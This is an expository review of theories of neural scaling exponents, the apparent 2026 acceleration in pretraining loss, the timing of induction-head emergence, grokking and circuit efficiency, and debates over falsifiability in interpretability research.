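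### Accounts in which the data set the exponent

Most earlier theories of scaling trace the loss curve to a power law in the data. In the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a network learns separate skills whose importance falls as a power of their rank. A larger network can learn more skills, and its loss comes from those it has not learned. Spectral theories apply a similar argument to patterns in the data, which are much like the eigenvectors that determine the geometry of word vectors. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/rank^a, the exponent for loss is again a − 1. Liu and colleagues point out that these theories agree with their own results for networks without superposition.

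Low exponents for tokens do not refute the quantization model, because the model is about skills, not tokens. If the importance of skills falls as 1/rank^1.91, the model gives an exponent of 0.91, as observed. But no one has an independent list of a language model's skills, so the 1.91 would have to be derived from the measured exponent. The same problem arises with features in a real network, where a researcher can fill in the unknown frequencies after seeing the result.

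Some data-based theories make numerical predictions. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) reports that Cagnetta and colleagues used the statistics of language to predict how loss falls with the amount of training data, and obtained exponents between 0.14 and 0.19. These values match the early part of language-model training, but later the exponent is closer to 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the data may control the exponent while the model's predictions are still vague, and a more general mechanism may take over once they are sharp, in which case both the data-based theory and the more general one could be right. Testing this would require predicting when the change occurs before measuring the curve.

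Another rival to superposition also predicts an exponent of 1. If many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors, averaging their outputs makes the squared error fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to networks that have more capacity than they need. Still, an exponent near 1 favours superposition over the data-based theories but does not, by itself, favour it over averaging.

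Experiments with artificial languages could distinguish these accounts. Researchers could generate some text in which feature frequencies fall as 1/rank^1.2 and other text in which they fall as 1/rank^1.4, then train models that differ only in width on each. Data-based theories predict loss exponents of 0.2 and 0.4, while superposition predicts 1 in both cases. To distinguish superposition from averaging, researchers could use a small number of features and widen the network until it has a dimension for each one. The Welch bound falls to zero at that point, so interference should disappear, but averaging should keep reducing the loss as 1/m.

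Shi and colleagues propose testing more directly whether interference predicts how loss changes with width or feature statistics. Researchers could measure feature overlaps and frequencies in one trained network, then calculate the loss for a new width or distribution before training a second network. This would test whether interference causes the loss, as well as the slope of the curve.

### Fixed exponents with free coefficients

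In 2026, Liu and Gore extended the idea into a general formula for a language model's loss:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀.

Here m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, and τ is training time, measured by adding up the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) over all training steps. They propose that the three exponents are the same for all current language models and that changes to data or design affect only the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ.

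The exponent of 1 for width comes from superposition. The exponent of 1/3 for time comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As predictions become more certain, softmax makes the loss and the gradients that drive learning shrink together, so learning slows predictably. The exponent of 1 for depth comes from averaging across successive layers, which make similar small corrections with partly independent errors. In a simplified network, loss could fall with depth ℓ as either 1/ℓ or 1/ℓ³, depending on how the layers divide the computation. Measurements on language models favoured 1/ℓ.

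Several other predictions follow from the formula without further fitting. A model has about 12m²ℓ parameters. With the best width and depth for a given number of parameters, the width term should be twice the depth term, and their sum should fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of parameters. If model size and training data are also balanced optimally, the loss above the floor should fall in inverse proportion to the sixth root of computation, so halving that loss would take 64 times as much computation.

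| Quantity | Predicted exponent | Evidence Liu and Gore cite |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1/3 | 0.31 to 0.37 in four Pythia models |
| Amount of data | 1/3 | 0.28 and 0.37 in two analyses of Chinchilla |
| Width and depth | 1 and 1 | fits to Pythia and Chinchilla with the exponents fixed |
| Number of parameters | 1/3 | fits to Chinchilla and Farseer with the exponent fixed |
| Computation | 1/6 | best models at each budget in Chinchilla and Farseer |

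The evidence on training time is the most persuasive, because Liu and Gore let the exponent vary and it still came out near 1/3. The exponents for width and depth are less certain. For Pythia, they estimated the fully trained loss of six models, then fitted those six values with three adjustable numbers. They accept that this is less conclusive and rely more on Chinchilla, which has many more models. Another group independently designed Farseer, a model family whose results match the predictions for parameters and computation. But its depth is always proportional to its width, so it can't be used to test whether either exponent is 1.

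The predicted shape of a model is a weak test of the theory. Using coefficients fitted to Chinchilla, Liu and Gore calculated that the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, and most real models have roughly that ratio. But any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible part of the loss by less than 5%. Designers who tried a few shapes would probably have ended up in that range whatever the exponents were.

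The new formula may also explain why the earlier estimates for width fell short of 1. If Chinchilla's parameters grow as m^2.52 and a model has about 12m²ℓ of them, depth grows only as m^0.52, so the depth term falls more slowly than the width term. With the width term twice as large, their sum should fall with an exponent of about (2 × 1 + 0.52)/3, or 0.84, which is within one standard error of the 0.88 inferred from Chinchilla. So far this only explains a result that was already known, but it also implies that the exponent for width should be 1 among models of equal depth, which an experiment could disprove.

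### A different exponent in a toy model

In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how superposition affects training speed. They trained a small "student" network to copy a fixed "teacher" that multiplies each feature by its own number. Feature frequencies fall as 1/rank^a, and the teacher's numbers as 1/rank^b.

If the student has a dimension for every feature, it learns common features first and rare ones much later. Its loss falls as a power of training time, with exponent (a + 2b − 1)/a. Chen and colleagues derived this formula and confirmed it in experiments. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is only 0.09. When they gave the student fewer dimensions than features, the exponent in the middle of training was about 1 for every combination of a, b and width they tried.

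The exponent of 1 comes from experiments and has no derivation. Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified version without the ReLU, which suggests why mixing features together would speed up learning of the rare ones but does not produce an exponent of 1. Only their students with superposition had a ReLU and adjustable constants, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of superposition. Adding both to a student with enough dimensions to avoid superposition would show how much of the acceleration superposition causes.

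The result could make the wider theory harder to refute. Liu and Gore predict an exponent of 1/3 for training time, and they cite Chen and colleagues' exponent of 1 as a sign that other classes of networks exist, each with its own exponents. If a new language model had an exponent of 1, a defender of the theory could assign it to Chen and colleagues' class. Preventing this requires a way to tell in advance which class a network belongs to. The theory partly provides one, because its explanation of 1/3 requires softmax and sharply concentrated predictions, whereas Chen and colleagues' toy model uses squared error. A language model with softmax, sharp predictions and an exponent far from 1/3 would therefore count against the theory.

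### Could new coefficients explain the faster fall in 2026?

The theory's freedom to change coefficients became important in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. These losses are from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and were measured on text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

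Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's loss curve. According to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 for three models released between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The two companies' figures use different scales, but both curves became steeper in 2026.

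With fixed coefficients and steady growth in computation, the yearly improvement should have slowed. If computation grows fourfold every year and the exponent is 1/6, the reducible loss falls by about 21% each year, so the improvement gets smaller as the loss approaches its floor. An acceleration requires faster growth in computation, a lower coefficient, a lower floor or a larger exponent.

We can't tell these possibilities apart from OpenAI's chart, because it plots loss against the date. Raschka said he would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. The floor is also unknown, so even more explanations are possible. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761. The table shows what would explain this fall under the 1/6 law, for three possible floors.

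| Assumed floor | Growth in computation, if the coefficient stayed the same | Fall in the coefficient, if computation stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times | 16% |
| 0.6 | 45 times | 47% |
| 0.7 | 1,400 times | 70% |

Every row fits the data exactly, as would any mixture of more computation and a lower coefficient. Other values would have fitted just as well if the loss had fallen twice as far or not at all, so the 2026 acceleration neither supports nor refutes the fixed exponents. Unless the theory limits how much coefficients can change, it is consistent with any sequence of losses across models with different designs and data.

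Some independent evidence suggests that coefficients did improve. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that Kaplan regards better algorithms as the main source of recent progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and datasets of different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Under the 1/6 law, a factor of 12 is equivalent to a coefficient 34% lower. This conversion is only rough, because they measured performance with benchmarks instead of loss.

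The timing has several possible explanations that don't involve a new scaling law. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once while using previously untapped computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports concerns that a change in how the models divide text into tokens affected the early figures. He also reports, but doubts, the concern that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Training on more code could also lower the loss on OpenAI's test text without improving predictions of other text as much.

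Some improvements would contradict the theory if they work as researchers suspect. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In its invented example, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. An improvement that only lowered the coefficient would save the same factor at every size. If the saving grew as a power law between those two sizes, the exponent for computation would rise from 0.167 to about 0.185. Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts models to keep the same exponents for time, width and depth, provided that the underlying mechanisms stay the same. Researchers would need to test separately whether the mechanisms had changed, because otherwise they could attribute any unexpected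 exponent to such a change.

A company could settle the question by training two series of smaller models, one using its methods from 2025 and the other its methods from late 2026. Each series would need models of several widths and depths, and both would need the same test text and tokenizer. If the two sets of losses have the same exponents and differ only in their coefficients and floor, Liu and Gore's hypothesis will have passed a test it could easily have failed. If the newer series has a steeper slope, the exponents are not fixed. The series would have to cover a wide range of sizes, because the difference between exponents of 0.167 and 0.185 is small. Over a hundredfold increase in computation, the reducible loss would fall by 54% with an exponent of 0.167 and by 57% with 0.185.

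## Predicting when a circuit or ability appears in training

Loss usually falls smoothly, but some abilities appear suddenly. A theory's prediction of when an ability will appear would be risky, because training can last more than 100,000 updates (adjustments to the network's weights) and the ability might appear early, late or never.

### Induction heads

Much of the work on timing concerns induction heads. Transformers move information between tokens with attention heads. For each token, a head weights the tokens so far and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" the first two times "Mrs" appears. At the third "Mrs", an induction head attends to what followed the earlier ones and makes "Dursley" more likely.

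This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds a record of the previous token to each token, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". The induction head then attends to tokens whose record matches the current token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Predictions of repeated names improved, but predictions got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where repeating the earlier "Mrs Dursley" gives the wrong name.

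The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens describes the observed curves, and nothing in the mechanism implies 2.5 billion rather than 25 billion. The smaller models changed at 1 to 3 billion tokens instead. The largest models had only about 15 snapshots, each taken after twice as many updates as the one before, so the change could not be dated more precisely.

Olsson and colleagues made a prediction from the mechanism. An ordinary one-layer model cannot form an induction head, because no earlier layer can supply the record of the previous token. They therefore changed the architecture so that each token's record could include the previous token from the start. If induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, a one-layer model should now improve too, and deeper models might improve earlier. Both results occurred. The prediction gave only the direction of the change, but it could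 easily have failed, because ordinary one-layer models had never shown the improvement.

### A formula for the number of updates

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a rule that predicts, before training begins, when induction heads will appear. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size (the number of text sequences in each update) from 4 to 512 in some runs, and the context size (the length of each sequence) from 4 to 2,048 tokens in others. They also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, and added six public Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion.

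To date the induction heads, they showed each model a random sequence twice and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current one the first time. This is the head's prefix-matching score. They plotted the best head's score over training, fitted three joined straight lines to the curve, and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. Their formula is

updates to emergence = e^13.26 / (batch^0.37 × context^0.62),

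where e^13.26 is about 574,000. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, but each update then uses twice as many tokens, so the heads emerge after 55% more tokens. Doubling the context size reduces the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

Aoyama and colleagues obtained the formula by regression, assuming a power law and fitting its three constants to 35 runs, including all six Pythia models. They excluded runs with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, in which no induction heads formed. The fit covers models with 50 million to about 7 billion parameters, trained on about 500 to 2 million tokens per update.

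The correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens overstates how well the formula predicts, because both are the number of updates multiplied by the batch and context sizes. The tokens per update vary about 4,000-fold, so even a rule that heads always emerge after the same number of updates would give a high correlation. In a better test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 runs at a time and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.93.

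Model size had no significant effect on the number of updates needed. The 95% confidence interval for its exponent runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a model 140 times as large might need between about half and nearly twice as many updates. This interval is still informative because the range of model sizes is so wide. The formula leaves out the learning rate, which was the same in all the models trained for the study.

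They also fitted a rule for whether induction heads form. They generated artificial text with a context of 64 tokens and controlled how often a token repeats an earlier one and how often the repeated token is followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens are repeats, the rule predicts that induction heads form only if the same token follows at least about 37% of the time. The rule does not hold for ordinary text. In their web text, at the same context size, about 17% of tokens are repeats and the same token follows about 7% of the time. Induction heads form there, even though the rule predicts that they would need the same token to follow 30% of the time. A possible reason is that the artificial text spread repetition evenly over all words, and real text may not.

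### What counts as appearing

Pythia 1B was trained with a batch of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, so the formula gives

574,000 / (1,024^0.37 × 2,048^0.62) ≈ 390 updates,

or about 0.8 billion tokens. This model was one of the 35 in the fit, so the example is not a prediction about an unseen run. However, Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to six of their own configurations, with three random seeds each and no Pythia models. The average coefficients from those fits give about 0.7 billion tokens for Pythia 1B.

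Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, dates the same model's induction circuit to about 6 billion tokens into training. Xu counted the circuit as formed once at least three heads gave the correct token 50 times as much attention as other tokens. The main comparison had no checkpoint (saved copy of the model) between 1.1 billion and 6.3 billion tokens, so the heads could have passed the threshold anywhere in that range. In a separate check at 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found that one head already gave the correct token 125 times as much attention.

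Others have dated the circuit in different Pythia models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models and found that induction heads emerged at around update 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) used 22 checkpoints for each of two models and found that the circuit emerged between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

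| What has to happen | Models | Billions of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best head's score starts to rise | 1B | 0.8, from the formula | Aoyama and colleagues |
| Induction behaviour forms | 160M and 410M | 1 to 4 | *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* |
| The average score of the top 2% of heads rises | seven sizes | about 2 | Yin and Steinhardt |
| At least three heads pass 50 times | 1B | between 1.1 and 6.3 | Xu |
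| All three of the finished model's induction heads have passed 50 times | 1B | by 80 | Xu |

These dates refer to different events, so they do not contradict one another. The last date is so late because the heads change during training. Xu compared the heads that first passed the threshold in Pythia 1B with those in the finished model, and of all the heads in either set, only a third were in both.

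The choice of measure can matter within a single run too. In the small language model studied in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), most of the change in prefix-matching scores came after about 8,500 updates, but the connection between the two heads had been strengthening since about update 2,000. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula separately to four measures of induction. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 64, it gives about 16,000 updates when fitted to prefix matching, but about 83,000 when fitted to the point at which the model's top guess becomes correct. A prediction that induction heads will appear after 20,000 updates could therefore be early, late or right for the same model, depending on a definition that someone might choose afterwards.

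The models of Olsson and colleagues were not used to fit the formula, so they provide a rough test of it. The smaller ones used about a million tokens per update and a context of 8,192 tokens, or about 128 sequences per batch. For these settings the formula gives 0.37 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues saw the change begin at about 1 billion. Their learning rate was still rising from a low starting value at that point, which may have delayed the heads. Aoyama and colleagues also suspect that the formula fails for long contexts, because finding the right earlier token gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Either explanation could be right, but each is an added assumption until someone tests it separately.

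For a fair test on a new model, researchers would have to specify the prefix-matching score, the best head, the method of finding the first bend, the learning rate and a tolerance, such as 20%, before training. They could, for example, train a model with a billion parameters using a batch of 64 and a context of 512, since the fit included no model that large with such small updates. Under the formula, heads would start to form after about 2,600 updates, or 84 million tokens. If they instead formed after a fixed 2.5 billion tokens, they would take about 76,000 updates. The researchers would also need to save the model every 100 updates or so and repeat the run with several seeds. Public models rarely allow such a test. OLMo 1B's first available checkpoint, for instance, comes after 2 billion tokens, when both the predicted and the actual start may have passed.

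Another proposal is that induction heads form once a model has seen enough tokens. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the heads still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the training examples in a 100-update window while the heads were forming. The examples that most influenced the heads were spread evenly over training. These results count against the idea that a few special examples in the window trigger the change. But a single token threshold can't hold for every model, because the heads emerged after about 20 million tokens in the runs with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 64.

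### Deriving the order of the parts

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a timing rule from the training process itself. In their task, a simplified two-layer transformer sees N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and has to give its label. They proved that, if all the weights start at zero, 19 numbers describe everything the network learns. In experiments only three of them grew large, and together these three form an induction head:

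- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose record matches it.
- γ copies the label found in this way to the output.

They then calculated how fast each number grows. At first, attention spreads evenly over the whole context, so its output is an average in which the correct label makes up about 1/N. Copying this average is slightly better than outputting nothing, which gives γ a gradient proportional to 1/N, so γ takes time proportional to N to grow. The gradient on β also depends on how strongly the first layer attends to the right item, which is again only about 1/N before training. That makes the gradient proportional to 1/N², so β takes time proportional to N². Once β and γ have grown, α follows quickly.

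The theory therefore predicts the order γ, β, α, and a total time that grows with the square of the number of pairs. Both predictions matched simulations of the simplified network. The exponent of 2 was derived from the theory rather than fitted to measured times.

The quadratic rule and the regression, in which doubling the context reduces the number of updates by 35%, seem to conflict because they describe different settings. In ordinary text, a longer context gives the model more predictions to learn from in each update and more repeated sequences. In the simplified task, each sequence contains a single question, so more pairs only add wrong answers to choose from. Aoyama and colleagues describe both effects but have no formula for how they combine. With one, researchers could predict the context size at which longer contexts start to delay induction heads.

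The predicted order does not seem to hold in Pythia either. In the theory, attention to the previous position (α) comes last. According to *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, it came first in both Pythia models, rising from 0.37 at update 512 to 0.95 at update 1,000, and induction followed in the same window. One plausible reason is that in real text, unlike in the simplified task, looking at the previous token helps with many predictions, such as common two-word phrases, even before the model can use it for induction.

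Other derivations concern networks with two layers. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes learning from very small starting weights as a series of plateaus and drops in the loss. During a plateau, inactive neurons turn towards whichever feature would be most useful, and the loss drops when one of them becomes active. The theory calculates the order, timing and size of the drops, and for one simple class of linear networks it provably becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) derives a similar sequence for a different class of tasks, in which a network learns directions in order of how strongly they correlate with the answer, strongest first. The word-vector theory of Karkada and colleagues gives a similar order, starting with the largest eigenvalue. All these theories need the statistics of the task as an input. Researchers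 have these statistics for word counts and artificial data, but not for everything a language model learns.

### Grokking and circuit efficiency

Some networks first memorise their training examples and give wrong answers to everything else. Much later in training, they suddenly start answering new examples correctly. Researchers call this grokking. A standard example is addition that wraps around at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible questions.

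Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises and a general one that computes the answer. Confident correct answers lower the training loss but require larger weights, while weight decay makes the weights smaller. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first, then gradually shifts to the general circuit because that circuit needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers.

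The theory's predictions follow from how each circuit's efficiency changes with the amount of training data. A memorising circuit needs a larger parameter norm as examples are added, because it has to store each one, while the general circuit already handles new examples and needs no increase. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching a certain level of confidence takes 30 units of parameter norm for the general circuit and 2 units per 100 examples for the memorising circuit. Memorising is then more efficient below 1,500 examples and less efficient above. Varma and colleagues call the crossing point the critical dataset size. They used it to predict two kinds of behaviour that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

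In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising. If researchers continue its training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, and accuracy on new questions should collapse. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers only remove examples. The theory also predicts that accuracy will fall sharply as the dataset shrinks past the critical size, and that the final accuracy will not depend on the strength of weight decay, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient.

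The experiments confirmed all of these predictions. As the reduced dataset got smaller, accuracy fell sharply from high to nearly zero, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The weight decay result is especially good evidence because, without the theory, one might well have expected weight decay to change the outcome, since it drives the process and affects how long grokking takes.

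Semi-grokking is a delayed rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly showed it. The theory led them to look for this new behavior, but this was a much weaker test. They acknowledge that the theory did not strictly imply semi-grokking, because training might also have settled on one circuit or the other. The theory would therefore have survived even if no network had shown it.

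The theory also assumes weight decay, although researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training has a similar, weaker preference for efficient circuits. That would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay, but it only fits a known result until someone derives a new one from it. The theory explains why a network should eventually generalise, but not when, or why the wait grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. Varma and colleagues also had to estimate the critical dataset size from experiments, because the theory gives no way to calculate it.

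### Weight decay as a clock

Later work has tried to derive the waiting time. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved it exactly for the late stage of training in linear models. When a model has more weights than its training examples can determine, some changes to the weights leave all its answers on those examples the same. Memorisation can leave large errors of this invisible kind, and only weight decay removes them. In the simplest case, each update multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, reducing the errors to 1% of their original size takes

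ln(100)/(0.001 × 1) ≈ 4,600 updates.

Halving either η or λ doubles the delay. Kim then trained neural networks on modular addition, and their delays followed the predicted scaling.

Other results suggest that the scaling does not fully predict the delay. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives the same dependence on η and λ and tests it on small transformers. With AdamW, the standard method for training transformers, the decay ran at only 0.24 times the rate derived for simpler training, a factor taken from the measurements. The reported median R² of 0.97 for the exponential curves is partly a result of selection, because it covers only the 39 runs with an R² above 0.9. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay is no longer inversely proportional to the learning rate when that rate is very small.

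*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, which held the overall size of the weights at a chosen level throughout training. Networks generalised at every level, but the wait before they did grew exponentially with the size of the weights. Making the weights 10% larger roughly doubled the wait in a simple network and multiplied it by about 4.5 in a network with attention. This shows that the size of the weights affects the timing. But the rates are fitted, so predicting the wait in a new architecture would require measuring its rate first.

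Even a perfect match with 1/(ηλ) would not show that a new circuit had formed. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models with fixed features follow the same law as models whose features change. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure whether the network's internal representation changes.

### Transitions in the toy model of superposition

Singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, explains transitions as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Imagine considering every possible setting of a network's weights and giving more credence to those that fit the data better. An arrangement of the weights can then gain credence by fitting well, or because a large number of slightly different settings work almost equally well. After n examples, the theory compares arrangements by their free energy, which is approximately

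nL + λ ln n.

Here L is the arrangement's average loss, and λ is now its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The coefficient describes how quickly the set of settings with nearly the same loss as the arrangement shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. If λ is 2, cutting the allowed difference to a tenth makes the set about 100 times smaller. The arrangement with the lowest free energy gets the most credence.

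Suppose a simple arrangement has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2, and a complex one has a loss of 0.08 and a λ of 5. With 500 examples, the complex arrangement gains 0.02 × 500 = 10 from its better fit, but its complexity penalty is larger by 3 × ln 500 = 18.6, so the simple one is preferred. With 2,000 examples, the gain is 40 and the extra penalty is 22.8, so the complex one is preferred. The preference switches at about 1,040 examples. The switch is abrupt, although both terms change smoothly with the number of examples, because it happens when one arrangement overtakes the other.

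In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) applied this to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues and derived an exact formula for its loss. With two hidden dimensions, they found that regular polygons of feature directions are critical points, where the loss is flat to a first approximation. Training tends to slow down near such points, which produces plateaus. The polygons' local learning coefficients determine which one is preferred as the number of examples grows. In experiments, ordinary training passed through the same polygons, moving from simple, high-loss arrangements to complex, low-loss ones.

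Elhage and colleagues had already observed polygons, so deriving them explained a known result. The link between each polygon's complexity and the order of the transitions was new and could have failed. But the formula uses the number of examples, while training proceeds in updates, and no known rule converts one into the other. Chen, Lau and colleagues conjecture that training follows the same sequence, and they describe their results as supporting this. The theory therefore helps predict which arrangement comes next, but not the update at which it will appear.

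### Where superposition and linear representation come in

Only the predictions about the toy network depend on superposition. That theory compares arrangements of overlapping directions, so without superposition there would be nothing to predict. The formula for induction heads uses only the batch and context sizes, and would be the same if every feature had its own dimension. The circuit-efficiency theory depends on how much parameter norm memorising requires. Varma and colleagues mention interference between circuits among the constraints they left out.

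Linear representation plays a larger part, mostly in measurement. To test how efficient the general circuit was, Varma and colleagues needed networks that did not memorise, so they checked that more than 95% of the size of the output came from a few known wave-like directions. The theories of feature order also describe what a network learns as directions, but they derive those directions from the data and the training rule. The general claim that networks represent features linearly is not enough to predict which direction they learn first.

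The derivation of induction-head timing goes further and excludes superposition. Muşat and colleagues assume that the vectors for all items and labels are at right angles, which requires at least 2N dimensions for N pairs, or 128 dimensions for 64 pairs. With fewer dimensions, the vectors would have to overlap, and researchers could make a prediction that depends on superposition by calculating how the interference changes the growth of α, β and γ before training any network. If the calculation gave specific delays for 64 and 32 dimensions, a few small training runs could test them.

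## Whether a young field needs predictions or a vocabulary first

Most of the predictions about when circuits form would be the same if superposition were false. How much this matters depends on what one expects of interpretability at this stage. Some researchers want its claims to be falsifiable now. Others think the field must first find out what there is to study, as biologists had to see cells before they could theorize about them.

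### The case for demanding predictions

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition, especially on striking pictures. One of their examples was the saliency map, a heat map meant to show which parts of an image led a network to its answer. If the map for a photograph of a cat highlights the ears, a viewer naturally concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears. But when other researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produced similar pictures. Edges look important to people, so the maps seemed right even when they showed nothing about the network.

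Leavitt and Morcos also warned against relying on intuitions from low dimensions. Points drawn from a bell curve cluster around the centre in one dimension, but in 10,000 dimensions nearly all of them lie about 100 standard deviations from it. The same caution applies to superposition, because its best-known pictures show polygons in a plane.

They then showed how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps. Their example concerns neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves.

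| Strength | Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | None, because "foundation" is too vague |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons | Finding none, which few people would expect |
| Average | If networks need selective neurons for accuracy, removing them should reduce it | Accuracy stays the same |
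| Strong | Removing curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If networks rely more on directions that combine neurons, removing those should do more harm | The harm is unrelated to selectivity, or one kind of removal does less harm than its supporters expected |

The strong version includes an early form of the idea that networks store features as directions. In that version, the idea has a competing hypothesis, and an experiment could decide between them. When a paper cites the idea only to justify using a probe, there is no competing hypothesis to test it against.

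In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a model that has to choose a gender for the doctor when it translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, and chooses the masculine "el". Researchers find a neuron that makes the model write "el", but it could represent either "doctor" or "male", because every doctor in the training text was male and every male person was a doctor. If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, whereas a neuron for "male" only passes on the person's gender.

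To settle the matter, researchers need new inputs for which the two readings predict different results, because repeating the experiment on more text of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

| Person in the sentence | Neuron means "doctor" | Neuron means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | active | active |
| Female doctor | active | inactive |
| Male nurse | inactive | active |

The neuron could also be active for both new people, which would suggest "doctor or male", or for neither, which would suggest "male doctor". Two new sentences can therefore distinguish four meanings that fit the training text equally well.

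Lee, Liu and colleagues graded four families of methods against their three standards, and no family met all three. SAEs got a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and failed on reproducibility. These grades are rather coarse, because the standards apply better to particular claims than to whole methods. Many latents change when researchers retrain an SAE, but others return almost every time, and claims about those latents can be reproducible.

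Researchers can want predictions without knowing what to measure. Lee, Liu and colleagues hope to use the geometry of a model's representations to predict which unfamiliar inputs it will handle badly. They acknowledge that this requires choosing a quantity to measure, such as the angle between two subspaces or the number of dimensions a representation occupies, but they don't recommend one. Somebody has to find out which quantities matter, and defenders of a vocabulary-first approach want to do that work.

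### What the word "cell" did for biology

In a 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to what the historian Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, where researchers do not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. They proposed studying networks as biologists study organisms, starting with small parts. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Claims about a circuit are falsifiable because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

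Olah and colleagues tried something similar with the neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. They inferred from the weights that each neuron is excited by simpler curve detectors with matching orientations at successive points along a curve, and inhibited by detectors with the opposite orientation. They then set all the weights by hand to implement this procedure. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals, which would have been unlikely if the researchers had badly misread the weights.

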